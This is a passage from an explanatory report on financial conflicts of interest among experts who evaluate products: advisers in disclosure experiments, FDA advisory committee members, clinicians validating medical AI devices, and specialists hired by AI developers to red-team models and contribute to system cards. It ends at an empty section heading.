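Even complete disclosure helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Each received advice from another student who could inspect the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, but others earned more if the estimate was high, and only some estimators learned about this incentive.

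| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When advisers knew that the estimator would hear about their incentive, they raised their advice by another $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical and went $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the incentive. But this extra discount of $2.67 didn't cancel the extra $4.00, so disclosure raised their estimates by $1.33, leaving the advisers better off and the estimators it was supposed to protect worse off.

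Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They later found a similar effect with estimates of house prices. Participants in these experiments were strangers with no professional reputation to protect, so the effect may be smaller among physicians.

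Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down. Advisers in the coin experiment couldn't do this because the researchers assigned the incentives. So disclosure probably does more good when an expert can still decline the consultancy or sell the shares.

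Physicians respond to funding statements when they notice them. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent internists abstracts about three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's quality and its stated funder: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or none. Among the 269 physicians who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The physicians also had less confidence in the results of company-funded trials and thought those trials less rigorous.

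The physicians marked down good industry trials about as much as poor ones, which critics of conflict rules could reasonably call unfair to careful researchers. Some discount is still sensible for a well-designed trial, because Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials favour the sponsor even when they pass the usual quality checks. But the physicians couldn't tell from a single line about funding how large the discount should be.

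Disclosing authors' conflicts of interest may have little effect on peer reviewers. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a journal of emergency medicine gave authors' disclosures to randomly chosen reviewers and withheld them from the others. The two groups' average ratings of the manuscripts differed by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. One possible reason is that reviewers who have the full manuscript think they can judge it on its merits.

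### How the FDA decides who may vote

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts, which meet in public and often vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency makes the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers' recommendations in most cases between 2010 and 2021, though it asked them to vote less often over time.

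The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the screening process in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026):

1. Before a meeting, each member fills out a confidential form about financial interests linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. For speaking, writing and expert-witness work, the form covers the past 12 months.
2. FDA staff decide whether the member has a financial conflict of interest. They also look for "appearance issues", which are relationships that might make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality.
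3. If there is a problem, the agency either recuses the member or gives permission to take part. Permission for someone with a financial conflict is called a waiver.

The FDA can grant an advisory committee member a waiver if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, or if the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work. At least 15 days before the meeting, the agency must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver. In January 2025, it let a member take part in a meeting about an injection for leg pain despite owning between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

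The FDA is less open about appearance issues. It doesn't publish its permissions for them, because officials say ethics regulations generally prohibit this. The public may therefore never learn of a consultancy that ended shortly before a meeting. GAO cites a study that counted 201 of these permissions across 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014. Hayes reports in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* that a voting member had a past financial tie at 27% of 385 meetings.

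Between June 2018 and September 2024, 17 of the FDA's drug committees sent 2,566 meeting invitations, and GAO counted 123 recusals (5%) and 51 waivers (2%). The cancer drug committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers, though it sent only about a quarter of the invitations. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the limit in 2012.

FDA officials told GAO that they rely on members' own disclosures and don't consult other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. Members may take a federal form more seriously than surgeons take a conference slide, but checking their disclosures against Open Payments would be an easy way to find out. The FDA also doesn't tell the public how it identifies a financial conflict. It withdrew its ten-step procedure in 2019, intending to update it, and by March 2026 it still hadn't published a replacement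 that a 2012 law requires.

Screening is also weaker for ties through an organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The relevant part of the FDA's form is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the page space, so members could easily overlook it.

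### Do members with ties vote differently?

Three large studies have compared the votes of FDA advisory committee members with and without financial ties. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) used transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud et al., 2009) repeated the analysis for the FDA with more meetings, including some about devices and vaccines. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years.

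| | Lurie | Ackerley | Pham-Kanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001–2004 | 2001–early 2008 | 1997–2011 |
| Meetings in the voting analysis | 76 | 172 | 379 |
| Tie to the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) | 1.49 if to the sponsor alone (p = 0.03) |
| Tie to a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) | No detectable difference |
| Ties to both | Not separated | Not separated | 1.16 (p = 0.48) |

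Figures above 1 mean that members with the tie were more likely to vote for the sponsor's product than members without it. The first two columns give risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals. Pham-Kanter's figures are odds ratios, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the risk ratios.

The early studies found no sign that members with ties to the sponsor favoured it, but they had limited ability to detect such a bias. A meeting is useful only if the vote was split and someone had a relevant tie. Lurie and colleagues had just 11 such meetings for ties to the sponsor, and Ackerley and colleagues had 39. Both teams also grouped people who worked only for the sponsor with those who worked for its competitors as well.

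Pham-Kanter found that only members whose financial ties were exclusively to the sponsor favoured it. Their odds of voting for its drug were 1.49 times those of members without ties. If 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, about 69% of members with ties to the sponsor alone would do so. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and none of its competitors, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the share to about 88%. The exact size of this second ratio is less certain because it comes from a smaller group. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016) adds that owning part of the sponsor or speaking for it was also associated with favourable votes, if the member had no such tie to a competitor.

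One possible reason that extra ties go with less bias is that an expert with six clients can risk annoying one of them. Another is that companies all seek out the most prominent experts, who are more confident in their own opinions. The data can't show whether either explanation is right. But the finding does mean that counting an expert's ties, or adding up the money, can misidentify who is most likely to favour the sponsor.

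The first two studies found some evidence that consultants to rival companies tended to vote for the sponsor's drug. The FDA took this as a sign that members vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may indicate a friendly attitude towards the whole industry. If so, the tie may reflect a leaning rather than cause it, much as some forensic experts favour one side before anyone hires them.

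*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that FDA advisory committee members' conflicts were weakly associated with votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly associated with votes against approval under a broader definition. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their conflicts did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members mixed.

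The evidence is much more consistent for members of the public who speak at these meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably compared with speakers without them. Companies can pay for sympathetic patients to travel to a meeting, so the difference mostly reflects who attends. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their ties but doesn't require it.

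### Would excluding members change the outcome?

A bias in individual votes matters more if it changes what the committee recommends. Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes without members who had any tie. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and it stayed the same at 4. The committee's recommendation didn't change at any of these meetings.

Much of the shrinkage in margins when members with ties are excluded is arithmetic and would occur without any bias. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and two members have ties, the vote without them is 10–0, so the margin falls by two even though they voted like everyone else. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes and looked only at ties to the sponsor, excluding members with such ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

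In their larger sample, excluding everyone with a tie would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Four decisions would have become evenly split votes, and two evenly split votes would have become decisions. Only one recommendation would have gone from favourable to unfavourable. In that 2007 vote, the committee decided 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for certain young children.

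Pham-Kanter's estimate helps explain why such cases are rare. In the example above, a tie to the sponsor raises a member's chance of voting favourably from 60% to 69%, or by about a tenth of a vote. It would take 11 members with such ties to add one expected vote, and few committees have close to that many. Lurie's team found no relationship between the share of members with ties and how favourable the committee was, so their results don't suggest that these members win over their colleagues during the discussion.

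Members with financial ties can decide close votes on controversial drugs. In 2005, an FDA committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, were too risky to stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. According to Lurie and colleagues, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs if members with ties hadn't voted. They left this meeting out of their own study because it took place after the period they covered and the FDA didn't class it as a meeting about a specific product.

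An FDA panel voted 15–11 that the benefits of Bayer's contraceptive pills Yaz and Yasmin outweighed their risks. At least four panel members had financial ties to Bayer, which they had disclosed to the FDA, and those four voted in favour. Without them, the vote would have been 11–11. They might have voted the same way without the ties, but the public couldn't know that. Excluding members with ties is therefore most valuable when the experts disagree, and the FDA can't be sure beforehand when they will.

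### Payments after the vote

A company can also reward an adviser later. In *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for *Science*, Charles Piller (2018) used Open Payments to track payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drugs it later approved. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six of those 40 received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

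These payments don't show that anyone sold a vote. Companies want to work with leading specialists, and the FDA wants them on its committees, so many of the same people would have received money anyway. But a member who expects to work with the industry has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no one has made an offer. The FDA's form covers contracts under negotiation but not work a member only hopes to get. Open Payments lists these payments only after the committee has voted.

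A cooling-off period, a required wait before someone moves between an evaluator and a company it evaluates, could be adapted to cover consulting fees. This would remove the most immediate reward, but some of the experts the FDA most wants to recruit might prefer to keep their consulting work and stay off the committees.

### Can the FDA find experts without ties?

The main argument against strict recusal is that it reduces the available expertise. In interviews for a 2008 GAO report, FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that the experts the agency wanted were the same people companies wanted to conduct research. John Calfee, an economist who sometimes consulted for industry, similarly told the Los Angeles Times, in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, that academics become prominent by doing research and that manufacturers then seek out the best researchers.

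*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) found that more experienced members were more likely to have needed waivers, according to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*. The researchers could identify alternative experts, but some of those might be unavailable or unsuitable, or might need waivers themselves. Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and argued that the data didn't support this conclusion and that the agency could easily find qualified people without conflicts (FDAnews, *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say*, 2007).

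The groups had some support from Lurie and colleagues, who found large differences between committees. Members and voting consultants disclosed ties in 51% of their appearances at the anaesthesia committee's meetings, but in only 10% at the reproductive health committee's. Seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20% or less. Lurie's team thought this showed that, with enough effort, committees could be largely free of conflicts. That may be too optimistic for the other nine, since some specialties depend on industry much more than others.

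The critics' best evidence comes from what happened after Congress tightened the rules in 2007. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that the law effectively excluded members with conflicts, that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply, and that members became more likely to vote for approval. The increase in approval votes counts against the assumption that removing people with industry ties makes committees tougher on drugs. It doesn't show that the new votes were worse, because the drugs under review may have changed and a vote for approval can be correct.

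*Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (Policy and Medicine, 2015) describes an earlier analysis by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, which found that committees with conflicted members were more likely to make recommendations that matched the FDA's eventual decisions. However, agreement with the FDA is a doubtful measure of good judgement. When the agency disagrees with its advisers, it usually favours approval, so a committee that leans towards approval will tend to agree with it more often.

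Limiting the size of members' financial ties might avoid much of the loss of expertise. In the 2007 study, the median interest among members with waivers was $14,500, and FDAnews reported no relationship between members' expertise and the total value of the interests their waivers covered. If that still holds, the FDA could exclude people with the largest interests without losing a disproportionate share of its best experts. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that it should also look closely at members who advise only the sponsor, even when the fee is small.

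## Medical AI products validated by clinicians with industry ties

Clinicians who validate medical AI products help gather the evidence that the FDA's advisers judge. They choose the patients, decide the right answer for each one, and often serve as the standard that the software has to match. Some also own shares in the company that makes the software or take fees from it.

### How clinicians test an AI product

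Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed the published evidence on 173 radiology products on sale in Europe and sorted it into levels. Lower-level studies show that the software works technically or gives accurate answers on its own. Higher-level studies show that it improves physicians' diagnoses, changes treatment, helps patients or is worth its cost. Of the 421 papers in the newer part of the review, 57% measured the software's own accuracy and about 24% reached any of the higher levels.

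An accuracy study needs a reference label for every case, which is the answer the study treats as correct. It usually reports sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but for many scans the label is what clinicians see in the image. Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, examined 17 studies of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. Ten used labels agreed on by a group of experts, two relied on a single expert, three used written radiology reports, and two combined human readings with AI. If the AI used for labeling is also the product under test, some of its mistakes can be counted as correct answers.

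A clinician with industry ties might unknowingly label ambiguous images in the software's favour, especially after seeing its output. Hiding the output and having several people label each image independently makes this less likely.

The people who choose the test cases can also influence the results. An external test set contains patients from a hospital or period that the developer didn't use to build the software, so it shows whether the software works on unfamiliar data. But they can still leave out blurred scans or diseases that are hard to diagnose, often for defensible reasons, and almost any product will look good on a set full of obvious fractures.

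In a reader study, clinicians interpret cases with and without the software, and researchers attribute the difference in performance to the software. The researcher's choice of readers can affect the result, since beginners may benefit more than specialists. Readers also usually know when they have the software's help, and those who expect it to be useful may concentrate a little less without it.

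Randomised trials assign patients by chance to care with or without the software, which stops an investigator from giving the software the easy cases. Industry ties can still influence the protocol, such as the choice of comparator or the size of difference that counts as acceptable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials. For many other products, hospitals have only accuracy studies to rely on.

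Antonissen and colleagues also checked each paper's authors, funding and disclosures for links to the vendor. They classed 45% of the newer papers as independent, compared with 49% in their earlier analysis, a drop that could be due to chance. Husarek and colleagues cite only 6%, so the share probably depends a good deal on what reviewers count as independent.

### What AI device companies pay clinicians

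Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, made the first broad estimate of company payments to clinicians in connection with these devices. They matched the FDA's list of AI devices to Open Payments, the public register of company payments, for 2017 to 2023, and found payments of $59.3 million to 46,315 clinicians. The annual total rose from $5.3 million in 2017 to $14.5 million in 2023, but this was still only about 1% of what all device companies paid clinicians that year.

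That averages about $1,280 per clinician over seven years, but almost none received close to that amount because a few large payments raised the average. Most individual payments were small, and nearly all the recipients (96.9%) had received food or drink.

| Specialty | Total | Share of clinicians paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | $7.7 million | 30.9% | $703 | $65 |
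| Cardiac electrophysiology | $7.3 million | 74.9% | $156 | $21 |
| Cardiology | $6.6 million | 34.4% | $136 | $21 |
| Diagnostic radiology | $5.1 million | 7.6% | $517 | $48 |
| Emergency medicine | $1.7 million | 1.0% | $2,298 | $471 |

The shares cover clinicians who treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In diagnostic radiology, the average payment was $517, but 90% of payments were $307 or less.

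Ten companies accounted for about 64% of the money. Biosense Webster made 82.5% of the payments to cardiac electrophysiologists, who treat heart rhythm disorders, and Ceribell made 69.1% of those to neurologists. Only 6.2% of neurologists received any AI-related payment, so a hospital looking for one with no link to Ceribell would still have many to choose from. Finding an expert without a tie would be harder in electrophysiology, where three quarters received such payments.

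These figures are weak evidence about validation. A cardiologist who accepted a meal at a sales presentation can look much the same in the data as one who labelled the company's test set, and Bergman and colleagues didn't link payments to the authorship of studies. Their main analysis left out research payments, which came to about $60 million, roughly the same as the total they included. Research payments are more likely to have funded validation work, though they often go to institutions. The register also doesn't cover software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, such as many of the AI scribes that write up consultations.

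Only 95 of the 390 companies on the FDA's list appeared in the payment data. Bergman and colleagues think most of the others paid clinicians nothing. Their check of a sample suggests that they captured 89% of the payments by value, so their total is probably somewhat too low.

Industry ties can also matter after validation. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, which may contain no AI and may do a different job. Bergman and colleagues suggest that hospitals without the means to test a product themselves may therefore rely on the vendor and on enthusiastic clinicians. Companies' payments went disproportionately to clinicians at large hospitals and teaching hospitals, where many of those enthusiasts presumably work.

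### Who commented on the FDA's AI proposals

Experts with industry ties can also help shape the rules on how much testing a product needs. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper about AI software that changes after approval. It proposed letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future modifications, including retraining, as part of the first review, and it invited comments. *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework* (Smith, Abhari and colleagues, 2020) examines who commented.

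Of the 125 comments analysed, 79 (63%) came from people or organisations with financial ties to industry, including 64 from industry itself. Only 10 comments came from sources confirmed to have no such ties. For the other 36, it was unclear whether ties existed, partly because some commenters were anonymous or gave a name but no employer.

The FDA could tell when a comment came from a device company, so Smith and colleagues were more interested in the 15 comments from outside industry whose authors had ties to it, such as academics with consulting fees. None of the 15 disclosed those ties, but the FDA hadn't asked commenters to do so, which makes the result less damning.

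Most commenters (86%) cited no scientific literature, and 4% cited a systematic review or meta-analysis. People with ties did no worse, citing research in 13 of their 79 comments, compared with one of the 10 from people without ties. The study can't show whether industry pushed the FDA towards weaker rules. Smith and colleagues didn't classify the opinions, because supporting the framework wasn't clearly a pro-industry position, and they couldn't see how the agency used the comments.

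The 2019 comments date from a time when the field was small. Smith and colleagues knew of at least 14 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. By July 2025, Bergman and colleagues counted more than 1,200. Published evidence has grown too. In Antonissen's review, the share of radiology products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% in 2020 to 66% in 2023. The comments are best read as a record of who responded early, when a few dozen interested parties could make up most of the response.

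### Two stroke programs and a shareholder

Some strokes come from a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, and doctors need to remove the clot quickly. Several companies sell software that checks scans for such blockages and alerts the medical team. In *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, Schlossman, Ro and colleagues (2022) tested two of these programs at the University of California, Irvine, RAPID LVO from the US company iSchemaView and CINA LVO from the French company Avicenna.AI.

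Peter Chang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Avicenna.AI and owns stock in it. Daniel Chow, another author, also declared stock in the company. The study compared the company's product with a competitor's. Chang worked on the data analysis and programming, and Chow worked on gathering and analysing the data. Both were also paid consultants to Canon Medical, which funded the study. According to the paper, Canon had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

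The team used scans from patients the hospital had examined for suspected stroke between December 2020 and June 2021. They excluded scans from other hospitals and scans too poor for either a person or a program to read. They also required each scan to have a RAPID result, which may have helped RAPID slightly, since any scan it failed to process would have been excluded.

The team took the initial labels from the radiologists' reports. Two neuroradiologists confirmed these labels, and a third settled disagreements. The paper doesn't name the three or say whether they could see the programs' results, so a reader can't tell whether a shareholder helped set the labels.

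| | RAPID LVO | CINA LVO |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages found, out of 29 | 26 | 22 |
| False alarms, out of 224 scans without a blockage | 32 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 76% |
| Specificity | 86% | 98% |
| Accuracy (share of all scans judged correctly) | 86% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 45% | 85% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few patients have the condition. Avicenna's product was ten percentage points more accurate than RAPID, but a program that never raised an alert would also beat RAPID on accuracy. It would classify 224 of the 253 scans (89%) correctly while missing every stroke.

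RAPID missed three of the 29 blockages and CINA missed seven, a gap that could be chance in so small a sample. The gap in false alarms is far too large to be chance, and it matters because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. A hospital that wanted to miss as few strokes as possible could still reasonably prefer RAPID. In their conclusion, Schlossman and colleagues reported both RAPID's higher sensitivity and CINA's higher accuracy and specificity.

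If the neuroradiologists had decided that two of CINA's seven misses weren't blockages, its sensitivity would have risen from 76% to 81%. The choice of cases had a larger effect. The team analysed ten other patients separately because they had a blockage only in a smaller branch, for which the FDA hadn't authorised either program. RAPID found eight of the ten blockages and CINA found three. Including these patients in the main analysis would have lowered CINA's sensitivity to 64% and RAPID's to 87%. Leaving them out was reasonable, though it also favoured Avicenna, and the paper reports the numbers needed to recalculate sensitivity with them included.

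Nothing in the results suggests that the shareholders biased them. An earlier validation of CINA, with Chang and Chow among its authors, had reported a sensitivity of 98%. Their new paper reported 76%. Schlossman and colleagues suggest that the sample explains part of the fall, because only 11% of their patients had a blockage. In the earlier study, 156 of 378 patients (about 41%) had one. Prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity, which is calculated only among patients who have the condition, but a test set built to contain many blockages may contain more of the obvious ones.

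The study had some safeguards. It used scans from a hospital's ordinary patients, more than one expert checked the labels, and the authors disclosed their ties and offered to share the raw data. Five of the seven authors who analysed the data declared no stake in either company, but the other two were shareholders, and the paper mentions no protocol registered in advance. Leaving the analysis to those five and registering a protocol would have taken little extra work in a study of 263 scans.

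### The Swedish mammography trial

Investigators in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial had much less room to influence the result. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial's AI group, Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas in images with intermediate or high scores.

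Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the hospitals' image archive automatically assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. The team used pathology reports on tissue samples to determine whether a woman had cancer, and checked its cases against the regional cancer registry. An investigator who liked the software therefore could not influence the assignment or the diagnosis.

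In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the similarly sized control group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

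MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it set out to show that the new method wasn't unacceptably worse than the old one. The team first had to say how much worse would be unacceptable, and chose a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The steps were then:

1. The rate with AI divided by the rate without it is 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88.
2. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18.
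3. The top of the interval, 1.18, is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passes.

It passed narrowly, and the same data would have failed with a limit of 15%. This is the same problem as the biologist's pass threshold, and the Swedish team dealt with it by defining the analysis in a protocol. Hernström and colleagues say that later versions of the protocol, which anyone can read online, changed neither the procedures nor the planned analyses.

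Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers under a headline about fewer missed cases. There were fewer among the women in the trial (82 cases against 93), but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. A university has its own reasons to announce good news, and people can prefer a positive account without owning shares in ScreenPoint.

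The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government funded the trial described in a 2025 paper by Hernström and colleagues. They report that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Nine of the paper's ten authors declared no competing interests. The tenth, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, had been on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers and had received a lecture fee from the drug company AstraZeneca.

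Siemens Healthineers has invested in ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. HospiMedica's *Siemens Healthineers and ScreenPoint Medical to Develop AI-Based Apps* (2018) reported that it would take a minority stake, and ScreenPoint Medical (2026) named it as an existing investor when announcing new funding in April 2026. Readers could spot the connection in Lång's declaration only if they already knew who owned ScreenPoint. Gommers, the first author of the 2026 paper, is based at Radboudumc, the Dutch university hospital that describes ScreenPoint as its spin-off in *ScreenPoint Medical raises $28 million for further development* (2021).

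Some people involved in MASAI had ties to the product's backers, but they controlled less than the shareholders in the stroke study did. The radiologists still had some discretion. They knew which group each mammogram belonged to, and Lång and a co-author, Ingvar Andersson, read some of them as part of their clinical work. A radiologist who favored the AI could have called back more women in the AI group and so found more cancers. That would normally produce more false alarms too, but the numbers were nearly equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read, and none of them except Lång learned the interim results until all the women had enrolled.

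This much protection took nearly five years, from the first woman's enrolment to the main result, and the trial tested one version of one product.

### Do ties go with higher reported accuracy?

Researchers can compare thousands of drug trials by funder and hundreds by the investigators' personal ties. There seems to be no equivalent of Ahn's study for medical AI, including medical uses of large language models. Such a study would compare the accuracy reported by authors with and without industry ties. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a 2026 review of a test that helps doctors tell bacterial from viral infections, notes that evidence on sponsorship bias is limited for diagnostic accuracy studies in general.

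The closest evidence is the fracture review by Husarek and colleagues, which separated its 17 studies by whether they had industry funding, as six did. When the software worked alone, funded studies reported a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, while the others reported 89% and 90%. If 300 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, the software would find 282 of the fractures and raise 98 false alarms at the funded studies' rates, compared with 267 and 70 at the others' rates. The funded studies therefore reported higher sensitivity but lower specificity, which isn't what a simple bias in the product's favor would predict.

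Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the two sets of studies differ in other ways. All six funded studies took their labels from X-rays, while two of the unfunded studies took theirs from CT scans. CT can reveal fractures that an X-ray doesn't show, which makes the test harder for software that reads X-rays. In one of those two studies, a product found only 42% of fractures. That alone could account for some of the gap in sensitivity.

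Reviewers may also fail to collect information about conflicts of interest. QUADAS-2, the usual checklist for judging bias in diagnostic accuracy studies, has no section on funding, so Husarek's team added one. The team recorded who paid for each study, but not which authors held shares or took fees.

The claim that industry ties inflate the reported accuracy of medical AI currently rests on an analogy with drug research. The analogy is reasonable, because a company can leave an unflattering accuracy study unpublished as easily as an unflattering drug trial. But accuracy studies are much easier to repeat than drug trials. An independent team with access to the scans could relabel them and rerun the same software within weeks. Researchers could also use Oostrom's method to compare studies of the same product by authors with and without ties. Nine of the studies in Husarek's review tested one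 product, BoneView, so there may soon be enough papers to try this for a few products.

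## Specialists hired by AI developers for red teaming and HealthBench

Physicians also judge general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and biologists, chemists and lawyers look for dangerous weaknesses in the underlying models. The developer usually recruits these specialists, decides which version of the model they see and publishes the results.

### From GPT-4's testers to a standing network

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released the following March. More than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's public report on the model's risks and testing. OpenAI chose people with earlier research or experience in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or industry careers, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably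 favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. It thanked 41 testers by name but did not list their employers or financial ties, and said that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans.

In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Testers had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those interviewed had earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. That is below the $5,000 disclosure threshold for US researchers with federal health grants, but a tester who later wrote about chatbots for a medical journal would still have to list the fee on the ICMJE's form.

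In 2023, OpenAI invited specialists to join a Red Teaming Network, a standing group it could call on for as little as five hours a year. OpenAI would pay members for their time and choose among them for each project. It also planned to seek new perspectives for later projects, which should make each expert less reliant on repeat work. Members could publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that their red teaming would often fall under non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely.

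One of the selection criteria was "No conflicts of interest", which the invitation didn't define. It can't have covered every financial tie, since anyone who accepts OpenAI's fee acquires one. OpenAI may have meant ties to rivals. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers with research or business interests may also gain an unfair advantage from seeing new models early. One of Murgia's interviewees co-founded a start-up that sells AI-based video editing. Nothing suggests that he misused what he learned, but early knowledge of a model's abilities is valuable to anyone in that business.

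### Who appears in the 2026 system cards

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported running most of the evaluations itself. For chemical and biological weapons, it also used panels of specialists and worked with several outside organisations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics. It named the organisations but not the specialists on the panels, and it gave the specialists' fields without disclosing their fees or shareholdings. There are good reasons not to publish the names of people who know how to make such weapons, but Anthropic could say how many of them own its shares or used to work for it without identifying anyone.

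OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise names a company, Gray Swan, as OpenAI's partner for some of the security tests. Not all evaluators are paid. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

A developer's summary can also differ from an outside evaluator's findings. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the day after publishing it, so that its account of findings by Eleos AI Research matched the latest version of Eleos's report, and it recorded the change publicly. Readers could notice such a difference themselves only if the evaluator published separately.

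### What the contracts allow

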